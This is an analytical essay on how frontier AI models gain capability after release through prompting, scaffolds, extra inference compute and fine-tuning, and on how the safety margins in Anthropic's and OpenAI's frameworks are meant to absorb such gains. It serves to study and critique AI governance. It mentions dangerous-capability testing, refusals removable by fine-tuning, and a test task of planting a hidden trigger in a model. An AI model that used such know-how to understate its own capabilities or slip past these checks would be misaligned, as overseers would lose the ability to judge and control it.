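# Capability gains found after an AI model's release, and the safety margins meant to anticipate them

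## Why a released model can become more capable, and what a margin is for

Once a developer finishes training a large language model, the numbers that make it up, called its weights, are fixed, but people can still learn to get better results from it. Users find better ways to phrase requests, programmers write software that lets the model run code or search the web, and anyone willing to pay can let it work longer on a problem. A model's best results can therefore come months after its release. This is welcome for most uses, but it is a problem for the few capabilities that could help someone cause deaths on a large scale, because developers choose their safeguards based on tests they ran before release.

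### Frontier safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, make these choices under published policies called frontier safety frameworks. In its framework, a developer names in advance the capabilities it would consider too dangerous to release without extra protection, and says what it will do if a model turns out to have one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It dates the first such policy to September 2023 and lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

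Most frameworks are based on a capability threshold, which describes a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical education who want to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Developers look for such abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several methods. The least demanding is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe by the developer. A more direct method is to test for a single skill that experts regard as a bottleneck for attackers, such as laboratory technique. The most demanding is to have novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without.

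If the results put the model at the threshold, the developer tightens security to prevent theft of the weights, and restricts or monitors what users may do. Nine of the twelve policies also include conditions for halting a release when the safeguards are not ready. If the results fall below the threshold, the developer releases the model with ordinary protection. This case is delicate because the decision to release depends on the model having failed to do something in testing.

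### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that passes a test has the tested ability, but one that fails might still pass with different instructions, other tools or more time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that testing can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. More testing doesn't solve this, because nobody has a principled way of telling when a model is at its best. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of a common class of software flaw on a public benchmark. A project called Naptime then put the same model inside different software and reached 71 percent at the first attempt.

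Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and much of it is mundane. In guidelines from March 2024, METR (2024) sorted test failures by how easily they could be fixed. Some are spurious: a bug cuts off the end of the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. These failures are poor evidence about ability, so METR recommended that evaluators fix them or count the run as a success. Other failures look real, as when a model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. For these, METR recommended an honest effort to fix the problem on practice tasks, then accepting any failures that remain on the final test. METR also described cases in between, such as a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. A fix for such a problem may help on one task and hurt on another.

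METR described all this as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation by these rules. It listed two possible causes for the failures that look real: a limit in the model, or software around the model that nobody has yet made good enough. An evaluator often cannot tell which it was from a failed run alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do, without an account of how the testers elicited it, is a claim about one testing configuration.

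### How an unchanged model improves

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) use the term *post-training enhancements* for methods that improve a model's performance after its initial training, at a small fraction of the training cost.

The simplest way to make a released model more capable is to write a better prompt. A model does a task more reliably when the prompt includes a few solved examples. Less obviously, telling it to think the problem through step by step has a similar effect.

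Tools can help a model with tasks it does badly on its own, such as arithmetic. Toolformer, one of the systems Davidson and colleagues reviewed, was a small language model with access to tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat the far larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Its developers had to train it briefly to use these tools, whereas current models can generally use tools that a programmer connects without further training.

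A *scaffold* is software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools, keep notes and check its work. It can help a model finish a long task when the model can already do each step. In the basic version, which METR (2024) described in an experiment with OpenAI's models, the model repeatedly chooses whether to run a command or take a step of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same general-assistant tasks under three scaffolds: a plain loop, a version that wrote a complete plan before acting, and one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Changing the scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, though part of that may be due to tools, since the plain loop used the web differently. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results went against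 the prediction. In METR's experiment, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a developer that tests with a poor scaffold can get a reassuringly low score that understates what the model can do.

Another way to get better results from a released model is to have it make many attempts at a task and keep one. The hard part is choosing which one. A majority vote sometimes works. If fifty attempts at a sum give 5 and twenty give 4, the answer submitted is 5. METR's most elaborate agent produced eight candidate actions at every step and took the one that a second model, trained on thousands of human ratings, scored highest.

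Finally, a model can do better if it is allowed to work for longer, using more inference-time compute, the computation that a model uses while answering. Evaluators often count this in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual small-budget test to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, gave recent models between ten and a thousand times the usual token budgets, had them summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The larger budgets added about twelve points on average in advanced mathematics and in a test of expert knowledge, but almost nothing on clinical questions. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when the budget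 ran out.

In those hacking exercises, and in half of the other runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. This is substantial help that a real user can't provide for many tasks, though a hacker often can, because they can see whether an exploit worked. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, in part by solving harder tasks, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate each generation's capability by more than the last.

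Fine-tuning, or further training on a modest amount of selected data, is another cheap enhancement, but it does change the weights. An outsider can do it only if the developer has published the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, or if someone has stolen the weights.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that when an enhancement requires fine-tuning, the computing cost is typically under 1 percent of the original training cost, so people who could never afford to build a frontier model can still improve one. Enhancements also combine, though probably with diminishing returns, and the team had too little data to estimate the total gain. In METR's experiment, however, the group's own tools and scaffolds added little to GPT-4 once OpenAI had tuned the model to follow instructions. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic further gains are hard to get from a competently tuned model. It still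 expected substantial room for improvement, and the GPT-4 of 2023 was a much weaker agent than the models that companies release now.

### The margin

Developers can allow for later gains by keeping a distance between what a model showed in testing and the threshold. This distance is the *margin*; some frameworks call it a buffer, a safety margin or headroom. Suppose that a single scale from 0 to 100 measured some dangerous skill, and that the threshold stood at 60. A model that scores 40 in testing has a margin of 20. If someone later builds a scaffold that adds 15 points, the model reaches 55 and the margin has held. If the scaffold adds 25, the model stands at 65, over the threshold and already in users' hands, with safeguards that its developer chose for a score of 40. The condition is short:

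*tested capability + later gain < threshold*

Davidson and colleagues suggest building the margin into the test itself by lowering the success rate that counts as a pass. A model then triggers a warning while it is still unreliable at the task.

Real thresholds are harder to work with than the number 60. Most describe what a person could achieve with the model's help, and developers often watch for them indirectly, by testing for easier precursor skills that should appear first. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill may be narrower than the developer supposed. The two may even appear together, for example because better elicitation improves both at once. A margin could still work, but the developer has to show why the gap should be as wide as claimed.

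A margin usually has to cover more than improvements made after release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for a safety margin that accounts for capability improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation during it, and safeguards that people manage to get around. All three use up the same margin. If the developer's tests missed 10 points of ability that the model already had, only half of the 20-point margin is left for the other two.

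For this reason, METR's guidelines ask evaluators to state that they believe their margin is sufficient, and recommend that somebody check this afterwards. Another team can try to beat the original score, or the evaluators can compare the capability they projected with the capability the model later showed.

### Under-elicitation, post-release gains and newer models

Reports that a model can do more than its developer's tests showed may describe different events, depending on when the technique behind the improvement appeared and whether the model's weights changed. If the technique existed at the time of the tests but the developer did not use it, the tests were at fault, a problem called *under-elicitation*. If the weights are the same and the technique appeared only after release, the improvement is a *post-release gain*, which the margin exists to absorb. If the weights have changed,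 people are using a different model, which needs its own assessment.

Product names can obscure the last distinction. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated version, with more training, in June. Any improvement in the June version is not evidence that the March version had become more capable. Under-elicitation can be harder to distinguish from a post-release gain, because a new scaffold often combines parts that already existed. The Naptime result shows a large gap in performance between two set-ups, but it does not by itself show whether a careful tester could have built the better one before the model's release.

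METR recommended a margin to allow for improvements made by the developer between evaluations and by malicious or reckless outsiders. A developer can schedule a new test around its own improvements, but it doesn't control when other people make theirs and may not hear of them.

### Testing the released model or an earlier one

A developer can test the exact model it is about to release, which gives the most relevant result but leaves only the time between the end of training and the launch for slow, expert-heavy tests. Or it can test an earlier model, or a snapshot from partway through training, and require a score low enough that the finished model is very unlikely to be dangerous. This relieves the time pressure but requires a wider margin, because the margin must also cover the rest of the training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring a mixture in which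 they test a nearby snapshot and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within bounds. The Forum considered these methods unreliable in 2025 and said that developers therefore estimate conservatively.

Testing the exact model that will be released does not remove the need for a margin. It ensures that the tested and released models are the same, but in the following year users will have scaffolds that the testers never saw. The Forum observes that elicitation techniques often develop rapidly after a new model comes out. It lists two remedies, which a developer can combine: leaving buffer room for better techniques, and treating a test result as valid for a limited time before testing again.

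Retesting is only useful if the developer can still act on a bad result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add restrictions or withdraw it, but once a company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies, so its margin has to remain sufficient for as long as anyone uses them.

For any model now in use, we can ask whether its developer's safety margin was larger than the capability gains that followed its release. If it wasn't, someone should have noticed and acted, but it is often unclear whether the developer, whoever built the technique that produced the gains, or a regulator was responsible for doing so.

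## What Anthropic promised: from a sixfold buffer to periodic risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the first version in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Most of the revisions were small, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 were rewrites, and each changed how the company accounts for capability gains after release. Anyone judging whether Anthropic kept its word about a model has to start from the version in force when that model was released.

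| Versions | In force | Allowance for later gains | Scheduled assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 to 14 October 2024 | Tests that trigger at a sixfold distance from the danger level | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
| 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 15 October 2024 to 23 February 2026 | A case that only "surprising advances" would take the model to a threshold | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of new techniques |
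| 3.0 to 3.4 | From 24 February 2026 | No stated distance | A risk report every three to six months |

### Version 1.0: the sixfold buffer

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. An ASL-2 model might show early signs of dangerous abilities, but it was too unreliable, or too little better than a search engine, to add much risk. ASL-3 would require tighter security and stricter controls on use. A model would qualify if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

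A model met the definition of ASL-3 if it already had one of these abilities, or if it could gain one through post-training techniques that cost less than 1 percent as much as its training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, this would allow up to $1 million of fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting. Davidson and colleagues' cost estimates suggest that most known enhancements would fit within such a budget. A model's refusals did not affect its level, because Anthropic assumed that a thief could almost certainly remove them by fine-tuning within the same budget.

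However, Anthropic limited these techniques to the best ones it was "aware of at the time", without specifying which time. If it meant the time of first classification, a released model would keep its level whatever people invented later. If it meant the time of each test, the same weights could be at ASL-2 in one quarter and ASL-3 in the next. The second reading fits the rest of the policy better, since Anthropic also promised to test every three months "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". On either reading, a technique counts only once it exists, so only the buffer could allow for techniques that nobody had invented yet.

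Anthropic created the buffer because it could not test a model continuously during training, so a model might pass a danger level between two tests. It designed its tests to trigger early and promised to run them after every fourfold rise in effective compute. Effective compute measures an improvement in performance by how much more training computation would have produced it. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that only just triggered a test would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

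Because the buffer had to cover training between tests, little of it might remain for anything else. Suppose that a model falls just short of triggering a test, trains until its effective compute has nearly quadrupled, and goes on sale before the next test. What remains is

*distance left = 6 ÷ growth since the last test = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5*

If Anthropic tested the finished model and it still did not reach the trigger, the full sixfold buffer would be available for later gains. The schedule did not expressly require such a test before release, although the three-monthly test would soon have followed. A model released under version 1.0 could therefore have had a remaining buffer of one and a half to six times, depending on when Anthropic last tested it, or more if it was far below the trigger.

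The sixfold buffer was also not a minimum. If a test triggered and Anthropic concluded that it was overly conservative, meaning that it left more than a sixfold distance, the company could write new tests and, after updating the policy, continue training. The buffer's unit, effective compute, was also awkward to apply to scaffolds. Anthropic proposed to track it through measures such as cross-entropy loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A better scaffold doesn't change that loss because it doesn't change the model's weights. Comparing a new scaffold with the buffer would first require estimating how much training computation the scaffold was equivalent to, and version 1.0 contained no method for doing so.

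Anthropic wrote that higher safety levels might need tests after every twofold rise, or "a more conservative safety buffer" to account for how quickly elicitation improves. This suggests that it either had not chosen the factor of six with that pace in mind or did not expect six to be enough for more dangerous models. It also accepted a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model could survive and spread after new post-training improvements, because the size of those improvements was hard to estimate.

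The appendix on autonomous abilities describes how Anthropic meant to build the buffer into a test. It listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to a web framework or fine-tuning an open model to add a hidden trigger. A model passed a task if it succeeded in one attempt out of ten, because Anthropic reasoned that people could easily improve a model that already succeeds 10 percent of the time. Passing half the tasks was enough to reach the test's threshold. Testers could spend about $1,000 on each attempt, roughly the cost of an expert's day, and had to raise this budget to allow for known optimisations that they had not yet implemented.

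These test rules are sensible ways to leave room for better elicitation, and a second team could repeat them. But Anthropic did not explain how one success in ten, or half of five tasks, corresponded to a sixfold distance in effective compute. The sixfold buffer was a design goal, and the rules were Anthropic's best guess at how to reach it.

### Clause 2d

Version 1.0 also had a rule, numbered 2d, for models already released. If it became apparent that testers had under-elicited such a model and that it could pass the dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers and examine existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. If it found an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers, then investigate what had gone wrong and change the policy.

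The clause took effect when the model passed the early-warning test, which was supposed to happen well before the model was dangerous. Anthropic would therefore have had to turn away new customers while the model was, by its own estimate, not yet dangerous. This is the sensible time to act, because the developer still has time to add safeguards.

It is less clear whether clause 2d covered a post-release gain. Anthropic wrote the clause to address under-elicitation. If someone built a new kind of scaffold a year after release and the model then passed the tests, Anthropic could argue that its testers had not under-elicited the model. The three-monthly tests count against this narrow reading. Anthropic ran them to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning, and a positive result for a released model would have had no specific consequence unless 2d applied. It is more natural to read 2d as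 covering later gains, but the wording is open to dispute. Apart from those tests, Anthropic assigned nobody to find out what customers could do with the model after release.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: the case against a threshold

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) contains no numerical buffer. The changelog explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for anyone to predict confidently the precise buffer a model needs. Anthropic still described such predictions as an aspiration.

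Anthropic had already run into this difficulty by October 2024, when it reported on its page of policy updates that in one domain it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions rather than tests explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Nobody can therefore say whether a model released under version 1.0 had the intended buffer in that domain.

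A number that nobody can measure gives readers false confidence, which is a good argument for dropping it. But Anthropic could find and report this shortfall only because it had committed to a number.

Anthropic replaced the buffer with a promise to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Under version 1.0, a model stayed at the lower level until it triggered a test, whereas version 2.0 required Anthropic to make a positive case that the model was far enough from the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

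To make its case, Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most serious routes to harm, and show by testing that the model lacked the skills those routes required. It would test versions without refusal training, because an attacker might get round the refusals or steal the weights. It would also consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

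Finally, it would informally forecast how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks at the next round of testing. These forecasts came closest to replacing the factor of six, because they required Anthropic to estimate the size of future gains. Anthropic called both of them open research questions and hoped to improve its forecasts enough to rely on them for judgments about risk.

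### What "surprising" and "widely accessible" exclude

The word "surprising" limits the promise to gains that Anthropic expected. Take again a model that scores 40 on a scale where the threshold is 60, and suppose that Anthropic expects better scaffolds to add 12 points before the next test. Anthropic can truthfully claim that only a surprising advance would take the model to 60. If a new scaffold then adds 25 points, the released model is over the threshold, but Anthropic has not broken its promise, because it did not expect so large a gain.

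Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because no developer can leave room for every conceivable invention. Version 1.0 had a limit too, since a gain could have exceeded its buffer. But an observed gain can be compared with a factor of six, at least in principle. Outsiders can't tell whether a gain was surprising unless they know what Anthropic expected beforehand, and Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability reports without specifically promising to include the forecasts. Without seeing a forecast, outsiders would find it hard to dispute a company's later claim that a gain was surprising.

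In a footnote, Anthropic also committed to describing in its public updates, where possible, the test results that it believed would show a model was no longer safe under ASL-2. An outsider with a new scaffold and access to a similar test could compare their results with that description without knowing Anthropic's expectations.

The exclusion should cover less as developers gain experience. Once several scaffolds have each produced a large jump, a developer can't reasonably call another jump of that size a surprise. A judge should therefore read the word more strictly for a model released in late 2025 than for one released in late 2024, although Anthropic used the same wording for both.

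Anthropic used "widely accessible" to mean techniques available to a "moderately resourced group" without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. This excludes what a government programme might build or what another AI company might achieve with unpublished methods. The restriction makes sense for the weapons threshold in version 2.0, which concerned people with a basic technical education.

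Anthropic did not specify when to judge a method's accessibility. The method could count from the day it was invented, or only from the day an ordinary group could use it. These dates may differ, since a method may start as a company secret and appear in a free software package a year later, while the model's weights stay the same. A strict reader would choose the second date, and would also expect the developer's forecast to include methods that were likely to leak or be rediscovered.

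Customers can buy inference-time compute without needing custom infrastructure or secrets. Gains from longer reasoning or many attempts therefore seem to fall within the promise, up to what a moderately resourced group can afford. The 1 percent rule in version 1.0 had at least put a figure on the cost of a technique, but version 2.0 gave none.

In the same footnote, Anthropic explained that it left headroom in case a customer using its fine-tuning products, or a thief who had stolen the weights, brought the model to a threshold in the months after testing. It said these effects were very difficult to estimate. The footnote does not mention the much more ordinary case of a customer building a better scaffold around the model as sold. The main promise does cover this case, because Anthropic elsewhere listed improved prompting and agent scaffolding among the methods it had in mind. But it promised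 headroom only for "the months following testing", so it must have expected another test before the headroom ran out.

### From three months to six

Version 2.0 allowed a longer interval between tests. Anthropic would first make a quick check, and would run a full assessment only if a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. This could mean either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods, up from three months in version 1.0. Anthropic counted improvements in these methods in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them.

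Anthropic said it made the change because the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test frequently when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It had finished its most recent tests three days late, and said the extra days had let the teams refine their elicitation and produce better results. This is a fair point, since poor elicitation makes a margin look wider than it is. But the longer interval also doubles how long a margin has to last.

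When Anthropic defined a threshold for AI research in Version 2.0, it estimated that effective compute had grown by an average of about 35 times a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied growth in training computation (4.2), better algorithms (2.8) and post-training enhancements (3), which it called an informal estimate. If enhancements improve an unchanged model at the same steady pace, they would multiply its effective compute by about 1.3 in three months, 1.7 in six months and 3 in a year. The six-month gain would slightly exceed the factor of 1.5 that the old buffer left in the worst case. These figures may be too high for an unchanged model, since some enhancements need further training. Gains also tend to arrive in jumps, so the average is a poor guide to any particular six months.

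It is also unclear how often Anthropic would test a released model itself. Anthropic applied the quick check to existing models "as needed", but it compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed. Once it had assessed a newer and stronger Claude, an older one would rarely count as notably more capable. In practice, the new model's test would replace a test of the old one. This is reasonable while the new model stays below the threshold, because an older, weaker model with the same scaffold should be below it too. If the new model crosses the threshold, its result no longer suggests that the old model is below it, so the old model needs its own test, which version 2.0 does not clearly require.

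The same rewrite removed clause 2d, and with it the automatic halt on new customers and any mention of a released model whose testers had missed some of its capabilities. The closest replacement is a section on what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The company could block certain responses, switch to a weaker model for some subjects or make its monitoring more sensitive. If these measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold, which is a stronger final step than anything in 2d. But it would take these steps only after deciding that the model required the higher safeguards.

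The next two versions did not change these arrangements. Version 2.1 added a weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded more kinds of insider from the security standard and kept the "surprising advances" test and its footnote. It was in force from mid-May 2025 to late February 2026, so its wording applies to every Claude model released in that period.

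### Versions 3.0 to 3.4: risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The main new duty is to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. In it, Anthropic presents the evidence about the models' capabilities, describes the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and explains why the benefits justify it.

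Neither version 3.0 nor Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of July, version 3.4, sets a numerical buffer or keeps the "surprising advances" test. Appendix B explains what became of the AI Safety Levels, but it covers lists of safeguards, not distance from a threshold. The factor of six appears only in the changelog entry that records its removal. Anthropic may discuss later gains in a risk report, but they are not on the list of required contents.

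This matters less for models that already have ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic plans to maintain for models that can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. A model with these protections needs no margin below that capability threshold, since crossing it would not leave the model under-protected. The relevant margin is the distance to the next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. A model released with weaker protections still depends on the margin below the first threshold.

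The timetable also leaves a gap. Since version 3.4, a report has had to cover Anthropic's models only as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. If someone builds a powerful new scaffold the day after that date, Anthropic can leave it out of the current report. The next report might not appear for another six months, so nearly seven months could pass before Anthropic has to address the scaffold publicly.

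Anthropic also promised separate analyses between reports. It would analyse a public model on release if the model was significantly more capable than any whose risks it had already analysed in public. It would analyse an internal model if it found that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed. A new scaffold could therefore prompt an extra analysis of an internal model, but not of a Claude model that had been on sale for a year, because the rule for public models applies only at release.

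Besides looking ahead, Anthropic must use each report to discuss changes in its safeguards, its decisions to use new models internally between reports, and any safety goals it missed. It does not have to compare its earlier beliefs about a public model's abilities with what users later got the model to do.

Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 contains a replacement for clause 2d. Anthropic has promised to keep its safeguards consistent with its reports or disclose the differences, and since version 3.1 the text has made explicit that the company may pause development or deployment whenever it thinks this appropriate. If a released model turns out to be more capable than its tests showed, Anthropic decides how to respond.

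The rewrite also affected models that were already on the market. For example, a model that Anthropic fully assessed and released in January 2026, under version 2.2, would have had six months of new techniques accumulate by July, but the six-month rule was gone by then. Anthropic was still accountable to the public for its claim at release that only surprising advances would take the model to a threshold. However, the scheduled check on that claim had been replaced by coverage in the next risk report.

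### Reasons and objections

Anthropic justified version 3.0 mainly as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused to build safeguards while the others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It also wrote that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid", and that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold.

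*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new text's basic design principle. A defence of the rewrite, *responsible scaling policy v3*, which someone at Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, anticipates this anger about the loss of "hard commitments". It replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had long reserved the right to relax key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

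The reply is accurate, since even version 1.0 included a procedure for changing the policy. But a revisable promise is still useful to outsiders while it lasts, if they can tell whether it is being kept. In 2024, Anthropic had already made that harder to judge for later capability gains by dropping the sixfold figure.

Outside review could make up for some of the loss. Anthropic must now obtain it when a heavily redacted report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and since version 3.2 the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request it in other cases. METR had access to a private version of the August report and other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's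 early-warning threshold.

Anthropic does look ahead in one part of its current policy. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models rather than the behaviour of existing ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic's forecast covered models it had yet to build and its overall rate of progress, but not what people might still get from models already released.

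Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 do not explain why it left out such a forecast. The collective action argument is about the disadvantage of pausing while competitors continue. Publishing an estimate of how much a released model could still improve, and comparing it with the outcome six months later, would take some staff time but would not require anyone to pause. The better reason is the one from 2024, that nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence. Anthropic was then content to do without a number because capabilities were improving smoothly. But in its section on misaligned models, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of the analysis.

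## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers promised

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) started with numerical triggers for testing and later dropped them. Their early frameworks called for new tests after a set rise in effective compute, but both companies now rely on judgment instead. Both also acknowledge in writing that other people may get more out of a model than the company's testers did, but their documents contain few, if any, commitments to retest a released model when that happens.

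### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2 of a policy first issued as a beta in December 2023. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High threshold for biology could help someone with a basic technical background create a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases such a model. At the Critical threshold, it must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

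OpenAI designs its tests to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. A company that met this demanding standard would have little under-elicitation in its tests, but the standard covers only scaffolds available at the time of testing. If someone builds a better scaffold eight months later, OpenAI can have fully met its standard and still not know what the model will do with the new scaffold.

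Because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in use and misuse. Barnett and Thiergart argued for the same view. OpenAI says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, but it doesn't explain how.

OpenAI could build a margin into its automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. For each test, it decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, and it could set that score low. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 60, an indicative score of 45 would leave 15 points for better scaffolds. However, OpenAI has no rule about how low to set the score and doesn't describe the gap as a buffer. An outsider would have to work out the gap for each model, and could do so only if OpenAI published the indicative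 scores along with the results.

OpenAI's promise about later techniques is a single sentence saying that it will monitor the field for changes in elicitation "and reassess our evaluations as needed". Read literally, this commits OpenAI to reconsidering its tests, which it could do by using a better scaffold on its next model without retesting an old one. A more generous reading would take "evaluations" to include the conclusions about particular models. That fits better with the remark about lower bounds, since there is little point in calling a result a lower bound if nobody will revisit it. On either reading, OpenAI decides when a reassessment is needed and has no deadline for making one.

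In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to run its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Doubling is a tighter interval than Anthropic's fourfold increase. A scaffold built by an outsider would not have set off the compute trigger, because it adds no training, but a new way of using inference-time compute could arguably count as an algorithmic breakthrough. Version 2 has neither trigger, and their removal is not among the twelve changes listed in its change log.

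### Whether an outsider's scaffold would trigger a review

Version 2 applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with. OpenAI's examples include every new frontier model, any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, and updated or distilled models that turn out unexpectedly capable. They also include significant changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features.

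Suppose OpenAI releases a model in January after finding it below High for cyberattacks. In September, a security firm publishes a free scaffold that makes the model far better at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI hasn't deployed anything new or updated anything, so the framework's wording doesn't require a review. If OpenAI had built the scaffold itself and sold it as an agent, the framework would have covered the agent as long as it substantially extended the frontier, even though the risk to the public would be much the same.

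A review could also start in other ways. The list only gives examples, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, so it could treat a popular scaffold as a change in deployment conditions. That would stretch the term, because OpenAI controls every condition it names. An appendix also provides for an urgent review when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for instance through "a change in our understanding of model safety". A startling demonstration by outsiders would fit that description well. But the urgent review is optional, and OpenAI assigns nobody in particular to watch for such demonstrations.

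OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. This helps with a model already rated High, where OpenAI may be relying on the claim that malicious users cannot elicit the dangerous capability. A scaffold that elicits it is evidence against that claim. The commitment does not help with a model rated below High, which has no such safeguards and depends on a safety margin.

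It is unclear what OpenAI would have to do if a review moved a released model up to High. Models at High must have sufficient safeguards "before they are deployed", and the framework has no provision for one that has already been released. Presumably OpenAI would have to add the safeguards or withdraw the model, but the framework sets no deadline and no interim measure like Anthropic's old halt on new customers. OpenAI did write a procedure for lowering its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and find that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI could have written a similar procedure for raising safeguards after an outside discovery.

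*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, credits OpenAI with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment". The same criticism could apply to the framework's passage on elicitation.

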